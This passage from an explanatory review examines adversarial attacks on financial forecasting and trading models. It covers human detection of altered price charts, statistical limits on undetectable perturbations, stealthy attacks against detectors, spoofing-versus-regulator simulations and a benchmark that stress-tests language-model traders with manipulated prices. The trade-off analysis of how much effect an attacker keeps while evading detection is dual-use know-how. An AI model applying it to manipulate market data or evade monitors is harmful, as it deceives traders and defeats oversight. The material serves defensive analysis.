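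The stricter claim rests on one example and depends on how the plot shows order size. Suppose a plot uses 256 shades of colour, and the attacker adds 0.4% to the shares in the book, the average for successful attacks on Ford's plain network. If the extra orders were spread evenly, they would change each shade by one step at most. If they were concentrated on two of twenty equally full price levels, they would add 4% to each of the two and change its shade by up to ten steps. The attack in the example was concentrated at the edges of the book.

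### The opposite claim about line charts

Wang and colleagues argue that time series are "far more visually sensitive to perturbation than image data". To illustrate, they changed one pixel of a photograph and one point of a heartbeat recording by the same proportion, 37.72%. The changed pixel is hard to find, but the changed point is an obvious spike.

They call this a toy case, and its comparison between a photograph and a heartbeat series is uneven. A photograph at the usual input size for such classifiers has about 50,000 pixels, but the heartbeat series has only 96 points. A line chart also joins each point to its neighbours, so moving one point shifts two segments of the line. This is easy to see on a smooth heartbeat but may be harder to see on a price chart, which already has many sharp bends.

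Wang and colleagues also ran two studies with 65 volunteers, again using heartbeats. In one, the volunteers saw an altered series drawn over genuine examples of its own class and over examples of the class the model had wrongly chosen, and decided which class it fitted better. Of 455 answers, 57% favoured the true class, 36% favoured the wrong one, and the rest were neutral. For two of the seven series, most volunteers chose the wrong class.

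In the other study, volunteers compared series altered by TSFool, the researchers' own attack, with series altered by projected gradient descent. In 87% of answers, they judged that TSFool's version fitted the true class better. The researchers attribute this to their measure of closeness to the class, but TSFool's changes to this dataset were also about half as large on average, so the volunteers may simply have preferred the smaller changes. Nobody asked them whether a series looked altered, so the studies do not give a detection rate.

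### The financial Turing test

The best evidence on what people notice in price charts comes from research on whether markets look random. Arditti and McCollough (1978), in *Can Analysts Distinguish between Real and Randomly Generated Stock Prices?*, reasoned that if price charts contain useful patterns, people who trade on them should be able to tell real charts from random ones.

Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2010), in *Is It Real, or Is It Randomized?*, used an online game to test whether people can tell real price data from randomized data. Players saw two moving price charts, with a new price about every second. One chart replayed real market data, and the other used the same price changes in random order, which preserves their average, spread and extremes but destroys any pattern over time. Players clicked on the chart they thought was real, and the game immediately told them whether they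 were right.

Each of the eight contests used a different asset, whose name the players did not know, and had 31 to 50 pairs of charts. Players could practise first on separate data, and the best players won gift certificates worth $10 or $25. In all, 78 people made 8,015 guesses. The researchers counted a missing answer as wrong.

Players did better than chance in every contest. Finance professionals were right 73.6% of the time and everyone else 72.2%, so professional experience made little difference.

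In a follow-up, *What do humans perceive in asset returns?*, Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2014) recruited 55 to 58 people per contest through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers in both games, calculated from the players' published scores.

| Data | Interval | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell 2000 share index | Seconds | 94% | 82% |
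| US Dollar Index | Seconds | 85% | 72% |
| Nasdaq Composite share index | Seconds | 80% | 71% |
| Corporate bond index | Daily | 72% | 72% |
| Gold | Seconds to a minute | 71% | 64% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | Daily | 58% | 56% |
| Canadian–US dollar rate | Daily | 56% | 54% |
| Corn index | Daily | 54% | 53% |

Players' accuracy varied widely between assets. They found the real Russell 2000 chart easily, but on daily data for shares, currencies and corn they did only slightly better than guessing. Gallagher and colleagues altered daily share prices, so the Dow Jones result is the closest to their case. Even when every price change was in the wrong place, players chose the wrong chart more than 40% of the time.

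The evidence for the corn index is also weaker than it first appeared. The 2010 paper treats each guess as a separate coin toss and gives a 0.5% probability of doing this well by chance. The 2014 paper gives 5.8% for the same scores, which matches a test that treats each player as one observation.

### What the players learned to see

Hasanhodzic and colleagues think feedback was the main reason for the players' success. One player reported that the real and random charts were impossible to tell apart at first, but that a pattern soon emerged. The real chart was smoother in the two share-index contests based on data a few seconds apart, and noisier in the gold and dollar-index contests. After learning the pattern, the player could often choose in less than a second.

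The 2014 results give some support to this explanation. In seven of the eight contests with shuffled data, players did better in the last fifth of their guesses than in the first fifth.

The researchers also replaced the shuffled data with series from a simple statistical model. These matched the real returns in mean, variance and the relation between each return and the next. Players could still tell them from real data in five of the eight contests. The researchers conclude that people were using more than the relation between successive returns. The model drew its random movements from a normal distribution, so its charts probably had too few extreme moves, which players may have noticed.

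These games show that people can learn to recognise a change in the order or distribution of returns, but not how small a change they can see. Shuffling produces a completely different price path, whereas capping the alteration at a few hundredths of a percent keeps the path very close to the original.

A small sawtooth could still leave a visible clue, because it makes each price change tend to reverse the one before. For one-minute prices of a stock with 20% annual volatility, alternately adding and subtracting 0.025% would produce a correlation of about −0.38 between successive returns. The chart would look noisier, and players learned to use this kind of difference.

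But a trader watching for an attack has a harder task than the players did. The players knew that exactly one of the two charts was false, and they learned the answer after every guess. A trader normally sees one chart, has no particular reason to doubt it and may never find out whether it was accurate.

A trader who becomes suspicious may also see patterns that are not there. Hasanhodzic and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment in which 40 people chose between two assets with random returns. Many kept finding trends even though they could check that there were none. In *Predicting the unpredictable*, Bao, Corgnet and colleagues (2023) studied how people use the apparent predictability of charts to forecast random series and real stock prices. Participants predicted prices but did not judge whether the data were genuine. If apparent patterns also influence judgements about authenticity, people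 asked to look for altered prices could raise many false alarms.

### How the chart affects visibility

The same alteration can be obvious on one chart and invisible on another. Its height on the screen is

height in pixels = chart height × (price change / price range shown)

The table applies this to a chart 600 pixels high. For a stock with 20% annual volatility, prices typically cover a range of 1% in about an hour and a half, 5% in six trading days and 20% in five months.

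| Price range shown | 0.02% change | 2% change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 pixels | 1,200 pixels (off the chart) |
| 5% | 2.4 pixels | 240 pixels |
| 20% | 0.6 pixels | 60 pixels |

If someone plots the genuine and altered prices on the same axes, the size of the gap in pixels largely determines whether the difference is visible. A 12-pixel gap is easy to see, while a 0.6-pixel gap is smaller than the thickness of the line.

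Zooming in helps much less when observers see only the altered chart, because it enlarges the genuine movements too. On the chart that covers 1%, the 0.02% change is 12 pixels high, but a typical one-minute movement is 38 pixels. The alteration is about a third of a normal movement at any scale.

Even a large uniform shift can be invisible. If an attacker raises every price on the chart by 2%, software that fits the axis to the data will draw almost exactly the same line, and only the numbers on the axis will change. The shift becomes visible when the chart includes the moment it began. On the chart that covers a 20% price range, it appears as a 60-pixel jump.

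Plotting returns instead of prices can expose a sawtooth. On a one-day price chart with a range of 2%, alternating changes of 0.025% move the line up and down by only 7.5 pixels. If the chart is 1,200 pixels wide and shows 390 one-minute prices, each price gets about three pixels, so the sawtooth may look like a slightly thicker line.

On a chart of returns, the same sawtooth shifts each bar by 0.05%, alternately up and down. At 20% annual volatility, neighbouring bars would point in opposite directions about 66% of the time instead of 50%. At 10% volatility this rises to 89%, and the alternation would be easy to see. A slow drift may disappear on the same chart.

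### When nobody is looking

Goldblum and colleagues note that high-frequency trading systems act too quickly for a person to check or stop them, so whether a person could notice an adversarial change makes no difference to the trade itself. Even someone practised at judging charts who needed one second to assess one would be 100 order-book snapshots behind the researchers' models.

Slower trading does not guarantee that anyone looks at the charts. A system that trades 500 stocks every five minutes makes 39,000 decisions in a trading day of six and a half hours. Spending ten seconds on the chart behind each decision would take a person about 108 hours. People are more likely to look at a few charts after an automated alarm or an unusual loss.

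A trader using daily data has from one day's close until the next day's opening to inspect it. The claims by Gallagher and colleagues about human observers therefore matter more in practice than the similar claims about high-frequency trading.

People can also review the data after trading. Goldblum and colleagues suggest using adversarial attacks to study a model's weaknesses after a major market event, when there is time to investigate in detail. An investigator can zoom in, plot returns and compare the records with another copy. An alteration that nobody could have seen during trading may then be easy to find, but by then the trades have happened.

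### An experiment that would test the claims

None of these studies showed people market prices that an attack had altered. A direct test could take genuine price series from periods when the model was trading and show people several versions of each: one unaltered, some with the optimised perturbation at different caps, and some with random changes of the same size. The random versions would help show whether people notice the attacker's pattern or just the extra noise.

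Participants should include people who monitor trading systems and people with no experience of finance. Some would see one chart at a time and say whether it looked altered, which tests the claim by Gallagher and colleagues. Others would compare two versions of the same chart, which is necessary to test the claim by Goldblum and colleagues. For order-based attacks, participants would need to see the order book as well as the price.

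The researchers would vary the price range, the time allowed and whether the chart showed prices or returns. They would give feedback to only some participants. Another group would make ordinary trading decisions without any warning about altered data, and say only afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong. This group would most closely resemble real traders who don't expect an attack.

For single charts, the results should include the false-alarm rate as well as the share of altered charts that people flagged.

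The test must also be large enough to detect a small ability. In an earlier study described by Hasanhodzic and colleagues, 12 professors tried to separate three real share-price charts from three random ones. They were right 55.6% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Players of the Canadian dollar contest in the 2010 game were right equally often, but they made 910 guesses, so their result was clearly better than chance.

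If each professor judged all six charts, they gave only 72 answers in total, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. About 2,500 independent answers would reduce the margin to two points. If people comparing two versions were then still right close to 50% of the time, the researchers could reasonably say that people had not noticed the change on that display.

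## How much effect an attacker gives up to stay hidden

A smaller perturbation is harder to detect but also changes the model's output less. Experiments with particular filters, detectors or people cannot establish how much effect an attacker must give up to stay hidden, because a better test might catch perturbations that these missed. If returns follow a normal distribution, however, statistical theory gives the error rate of the best possible test, and therefore the largest effect an attacker can have at a given risk of detection.

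### The best possible test

Suppose a defender examines a list of returns, r. Genuine returns have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. An attacker may have added a fixed perturbation δ, which lists the shift in each return. The defender knows Σ and δ, and only has to decide whether the attacker added δ.

The best test compares how likely the observed returns are with and without the perturbation. For normal returns, this comparison depends on a single weighted sum:

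S = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and it gives less weight to returns that vary a lot anyway. On genuine data S averages zero, and on altered data it averages d², where

d = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

The standard deviation of S is d in both cases, so the two averages are d standard deviations apart. This d is the Mahalanobis distance that banks use in stress tests, applied here to the perturbation. If altered and genuine data are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is to call the data altered when S is above the halfway point, d²/2. It is wrong with probability

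error = Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At d = 0 the error is 50%, the same as guessing. Under these assumptions, no formula, neural network or person can do better with the same data.

### The largest effect for a given d

For small changes, a forecasting model is roughly linear, so a perturbation changes its forecast by about gᵀδ. The gradient g lists how much the forecast changes for each unit of change in each return. Among all perturbations with the same d, the largest possible effect is

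largest effect = d · √(gᵀ Σ g)

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the dot product of two vectors to the product of their lengths. The square root is the standard deviation of the model's forecasts on genuine data. At d = 1, an attacker can shift a forecast by at most one such standard deviation, and halving d halves that limit.

FGSM usually achieves less than this maximum because it shifts every return by the same amount. If a forecast depended almost entirely on one of 25 independent, equally volatile returns, FGSM would achieve about a fifth of the maximum effect at the same d.

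As d falls, the effect on trading decisions falls proportionally less. If a linear model predicts a rise whenever its forecast is above zero, and this happens half the time on genuine data, shifting every forecast up by d standard deviations raises the share of "rise" predictions to Φ(d). The last column of the table gives the share of attacks the best test would catch at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| d | "Rise" predictions | Error of best test | Caught at 1% false alarms |
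|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 40% | 3% |
| 1 | 84% | 31% | 9% |
| 2 | 98% | 16% | 37% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 7% | 75% |

Reducing d from 2 to 1 lowers the attacker's share of "rise" predictions by 14 percentage points but cuts the share of attacks caught from 37% to 9%. A strong attack can therefore become much harder to detect while losing little of its effect. Similarly, Goldblum and colleagues found that penalising the size of an attacker's orders reduced their size much more than the number of successes. Reducing d below 1 helps the attacker less, because the test already misses most single attacks and each further reduction loses more "rise" predictions.

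### Twenty-five returns

If an attacker shifts each of 25 independent returns by 0.4 standard deviations, then d = 0.4 × √25 = 2, and a defender who knows the pattern has an error rate of 16%. The direction of each shift does not affect d.

A defender who does not know the pattern can use a total-energy test, which divides each return by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. For 25 genuine returns, the total averages 25 with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The perturbation raises the average by d² = 4, or about 0.6 standard deviations, so the error rate is about 40%, not much better than guessing.

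The total-energy test would need about 12.5 times as many returns to match the power of the test for a known pattern. This disadvantage grows as the perturbation shrinks. If the attacker halves the shifts, a defender who knows the pattern needs four times as much data to compensate, and one who doesn't know it needs 16 times as much.

In the one-minute attack by Nehemya and colleagues, the average price change of 0.025% was about 0.4 standard deviations of the one-minute return for a stock with 20% annual volatility. But the attack changed prices, and the resulting changes in returns depend on the pattern of the price changes. The table compares three patterns over 25 one-minute prices, with no price changed by more than 0.025%.

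| Pattern | Returns affected | d | Error of best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset that starts within the window | 1, by 0.4σ | 0.4 | 42% |
| Up and down in alternate five-minute blocks | 4, by 0.8σ | 1.6 | 22% |
| Up and down in alternate minutes | 24, by 0.8σ | 3.8 | 3% |

These figures assume the defender has only the altered returns. If the defender also has a second price feed, the relevant noise is the mismatch between the feeds, which can be much smaller than ordinary price movements. With a one-second clock difference, the typical mismatch for this stock is about 0.008%, so a change of 0.025% is about three standard deviations. If any of the three patterns altered all 25 prices by that amount, d would be about 15.

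### Repeated use of one pattern

When an attacker adds the same pattern to k independent windows, each window contributes d² to the evidence, so the combined detectability is d · √k. If d = 2, the combined detectability is 4 after four uses and 6 after nine. The error rate of the best test falls from 16% after one use to 2.3% after four and 0.1% after nine.

A trading day contains 15 separate 25-minute windows. To keep the combined d for the day at 2, an attacker would have to reduce d to about 0.5 in each window. In the linear model above, this would lower the share of "rise" predictions from 98% to about 70%. Keeping the combined d at 2 over 30 trading days would lower the share to 54%, and the attack would have almost no effect.

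The defender can detect a repeated pattern without knowing it in advance, as long as it starts at known times. Averaging the windows return by return cancels much of the genuine movement and leaves the pattern in place. After ten uses, a total-energy test on the averaged window would give a result 5.7 standard deviations from normal. Summing the energy of the ten windows without averaging them first would give only 1.8.

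An attacker can use a universal perturbation without knowing future prices, but repeating it is a weakness because it leaves the same trace each time. This helps defenders less if they don't know the starting times, because the windows may not line up.

### A variance test of the Google cap

The perturbation may also differ from window to window, as it did when Gallagher and colleagues attacked their model of Google's share price in 2022. A defender could then check whether the variance of the price changes is unusually high. The published figures suggest that the genuine changes had a root mean square of about $6.90. If the attack adds or subtracts $4.54 each day, and the signs are unrelated to the genuine changes, the variance rises by

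(4.54 / 6.90)² = 0.43, or 43%

Whether this is noticeable depends on how much the measured variance fluctuates by chance. For n independent price changes with kurtosis κ, the standard error of the variance, as a fraction of its true value, is approximately

√((κ − 1) / n)

The table shows the 43% rise divided by this standard error. A kurtosis of 3 is that of a normal distribution, 5.74 comes from Luszczynski's sample of one stock's returns, and 15 is an illustrative value for very heavy tails.

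| Days | κ = 3 | κ = 5.74 | κ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 300 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

One 30-day window gives weak evidence of an attack. With 300 days, the evidence is very strong under a normal distribution but only borderline with very heavy tails. Volatility clustering weakens the evidence further, because a turbulent year can raise the variance by much more than 43% without any attack.

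The result also depends on what the cap applies to, which Gallagher and colleagues do not make clear. If the cap applies to prices and the signs are random, the variance of the price changes rises by 87%. For 30 days of normally distributed price changes, that is a rise of 3.4 standard errors.

The signs of the alterations may not be random either. The variance would rise by about 130% if every alteration had the same sign as the genuine price change, and fall by about 43% if they all had the opposite sign. A defender should therefore investigate unusually low as well as unusually high variance.

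The single-value attack would be much harder to find this way. Changing one day in 30 by $10.42 raises the average squared price change by only about 8%. Even when the pattern is known, the attack's d is about 1.5, compared with 3.6 for FGSM.

### Detection error probabilities in economics

Economists use the same error rate to decide which mistakes in a model are worth worrying about. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) describes an investor who suspects that their model of the economy is slightly wrong and makes decisions that allow for a worst-case alternative. Without some limit, that alternative could be absurdly pessimistic, so the paper restricts it to models that the available data could not easily rule out.

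Their measure is the detection error probability. Someone who considers both models equally likely picks the one that fits the data better, and the measure is the average chance of picking the wrong one. In their simplest case, the alternative shifts the average growth of the economy by a constant amount, |ĝ|, measured in standard deviations per quarter. After N quarters,

d = |ĝ| · √N

which is the same rule as for a repeated perturbation. The table gives their results for 200 quarters, or 50 years. The upper bound, ½ · e^(−d²/8), is useful for more complicated models in which the exact error is hard to calculate.

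| Shift per quarter | d | Detection error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 44.4% | 49.5% |
| 0.10 | 1.4 | 24.0% | 38.9% |
| 0.20 | 2.8 | 7.9% | 18.4% |
| 0.40 | 5.7 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Anderson and colleagues consider shifts of somewhat less than 0.2 difficult to detect and shifts of 0.4 easy. In their model, the shift also equals the extra return per unit of risk that investors demand because the investors distrust their own model. Anderson and colleagues conclude that errors too small to detect reliably could explain a substantial part of the high returns on shares. As with adversarial perturbations, a change that is hard to see in the data can greatly affect decisions.

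Differences in volatility are easier to detect than differences in average growth because more frequent observations improve the estimate of volatility, while the estimate of the average improves only with a longer observation period. If an attacker can change each price by at most 2% and daily volatility is 1.63%, a steady drift from −2% to +2% over 100 days has a d of only about 0.25, and recording prices every minute instead of every day would not increase it. Alternating between +2% and −2% each day gives a d of about 24.

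The detection problem is deliberately simple. It compares only two models, treats both kinds of error as equally bad and ends after a fixed amount of data. Giving the two models equal odds is reasonable for an investor with no reason to prefer either, but not for a trader who expects attacks to be rare. If only one window in 1,000 is altered and d = 2, the rule that makes the fewest errors overall catches 0.7% of attacks, because almost every alarm at a lower threshold would be false. A trader who would lose much more from a missed attack than from a false alarm should accept more errors to catch more attacks.

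### Attacks that do not raise the alarm rate

Research on control systems often defines a hidden attack in terms of the detector in use. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, call an attack stealthy if it does not raise the detector's alarm rate above its normal false-alarm rate. They argue that real attackers are limited by the risk of detection rather than by an arbitrary cap on perturbation size.

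This definition can allow very large changes. In some linear systems, an input can grow steadily while the output that the detector monitors hardly moves. An attack can also be stealthy against one detector and obvious to another, whereas a small d limits what any test of the same data can find. Because the definition only counts alarms, it would include an attack that always kept the detector's score just below the threshold, even though a defender who looked at the whole distribution of scores would notice it.

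Anand and Pappas tested a state-space forecaster, which summarises past data in a hidden state and updates it at every step. The forecaster used 84 hours of one customer's electricity consumption to predict the next 12 hours. They assumed the attacker knew the forecaster, the detector and its threshold. They retrained the forecaster on attacked data, separately for each kind of limit on the attacker. The table gives the average absolute forecasting error after retraining.

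| Limit on the attacker | False alarms | Error without attack | Error under attack | Size of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder detector | 4 to 5 a month | 46.4 | 224.9 | 634 |
| Forecast-error detector | 2 to 3 a year | 46.2 | 107.9 | 236 |
| Cap on the perturbation | | 46.4 | 153.9 | 397 |

One detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the data and reconstructs them, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. The other raises an alarm if the forecasts are too far from the actual values.

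Total error is the more relevant measure of protection, because a stealthy attacker has no reason to keep the perturbation small. The forecast-error detector limited total error to less than half of what the autoencoder allowed, with far fewer false alarms. This comparison is rough, because the forecasters differed and the test used only 50 points in time. The researchers instead divide the error by the size of the attack and conclude that the autoencoder protects better, with 0.35 units of error per unit of perturbation compared with 0.46 for the forecast-error detector.

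In another experiment, the attacker had no access to the forecaster. On daily births in the United States, this attack raised the average error to 922, while a gradient-based attack left it at about 380, almost the same as without an attack. However, the method used the actual future values to stay below the detector's threshold, so it cannot be used on prices, because nobody knows future prices. None of the experiments used financial data.

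### When the detector learns too

A defender can also retrain a detector after each new kind of attack. Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, simulated this as a contest between a regulator and a spoofer. The regulator trained a detector to tell the spoofer's orders from those of a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. A neural network then altered the spoofer's orders to evade the detector while trying to preserve their effect on the price. The regulator retrained the detector on the altered orders, and the contest continued for three rounds.

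The table measures the price effect relative to that of the original spoofing.

| Orders | Price effect | Profit | Caught by existing detector | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | 1.00 | 411 | | 100% |
| After round 1 | 0.50 | 362 | 0.6% | 100% |
| After round 2 | 0.30 | 310 | 0% | 100% |
| After round 3 | 0.22 | 303 | 0% | 100% |
| Market maker | 0.15 | 121 | | |
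| Same trader without spoofing | 0 | 324 | | |

The attacker gave up half of its price effect to evade the original detector and nearly 80% to evade the third. The remaining 0.22 is an overestimate, because the measure counts price movements in the wrong direction as zero. A trader with no effect on average can therefore still have a positive score. The market maker scored 0.15 without trying to move the price in either direction.

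After the second round, the spoofer earned no more than it would have by making its genuine trades without deceptive orders. The altered orders were also more likely to be filled by accident, a risk the original spoofing had avoided.

The simulation gave the regulator an important advantage, because each new detector learned from thousands of labelled examples of the latest evasion. Wang and Wellman point out that real records of confirmed manipulation do not exist in such numbers. In every round, the spoofer succeeded against the detector in place at the time. The researchers add that a cleverer adaptation might preserve more of the spoofing's effect.

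*Learning Not to Spoof* found in simulations that looking less like a spoofer reduces profit. Smaller spoofing orders drew less response from other traders and earned less. When a spoofing recogniser steered a profit-seeking trading agent away from spoofing, the agent still made a profit, but less than it would have made by spoofing.

### Choosing when to attack

An attacker can also alter less data by attacking only occasionally. If a defender knows the pattern and the times, altering a tenth of the returns by the same amount lowers d by a factor of about three.

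*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) tested selective timing on household electricity data. The attack altered fewer than 10% of time steps, chosen by the width of the model's prediction interval, the range it predicts for the next value. On the attacked steps, the forecasting error was up to 2.17 times that of a non-selective attack on one dataset and 2.42 times on another.

The choice of steps probably explains these ratios more than the perturbations do. The attack was applied to steps with wide intervals, which normally mean the model is uncertain, although the paper describes the model as confident at these steps. Many of them fell at times of peak demand, when forecasts may be poor anyway, and the paper does not report the error on the same steps without an attack.

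The results at different caps support this explanation. When the cap on FGSM tripled from 0.05 to 0.15 on the first dataset, the error under the non-selective attack doubled, from 0.117 to 0.237, but the error under the selective attack rose by only 17%, from 0.253 to 0.297. If the perturbations had caused most of the error under the selective attack, tripling the cap should have increased it more.

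The selective attack also lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With FGSM at the smallest cap, the score fell from 0.369 to 0.165. But Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report that the detector still caught a large fraction of the attacks, and they attribute the lower score to many false alarms on unaltered data.

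### Models that hardly react

If a model's forecasts never vary, their standard deviation is zero, so by the formula for the largest effect, no perturbation can shift them. Such a model cannot respond to genuine news either, so a trading system can seem robust simply because it ignores the data.

Some language models may have behaved this way in *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes simulated cryptocurrency trading. It gives each model four versions of historical prices: unaltered, with 2% random noise, with false breakouts and altered trends, and with false signals aimed at common trading rules. Scores from 0 to 100 combine returns, risk and the share of winning trades.

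| Model | Unaltered | Noise | Altered trends | False signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |

Seven of the 12 models in the main results, including Grok 4.1 Fast, scored between about 32 and 34 on every version. Yuan and colleagues infer that these models hardly traded or bought and held, but do not report the number of trades. GPT-5.2 and two others had higher scores that were also stable, so a stable score does not always mean that a model was inactive.

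Gemma3-27B had the best score on unaltered prices and lost almost half of it when the researchers added noise. The false signals did less damage, but the researchers designed them to mislead common trading rules and did not optimise them against any particular model. GPT-4o did better with them than without. Each model had only one run on six trading tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Newer models have replaced several of those tested.
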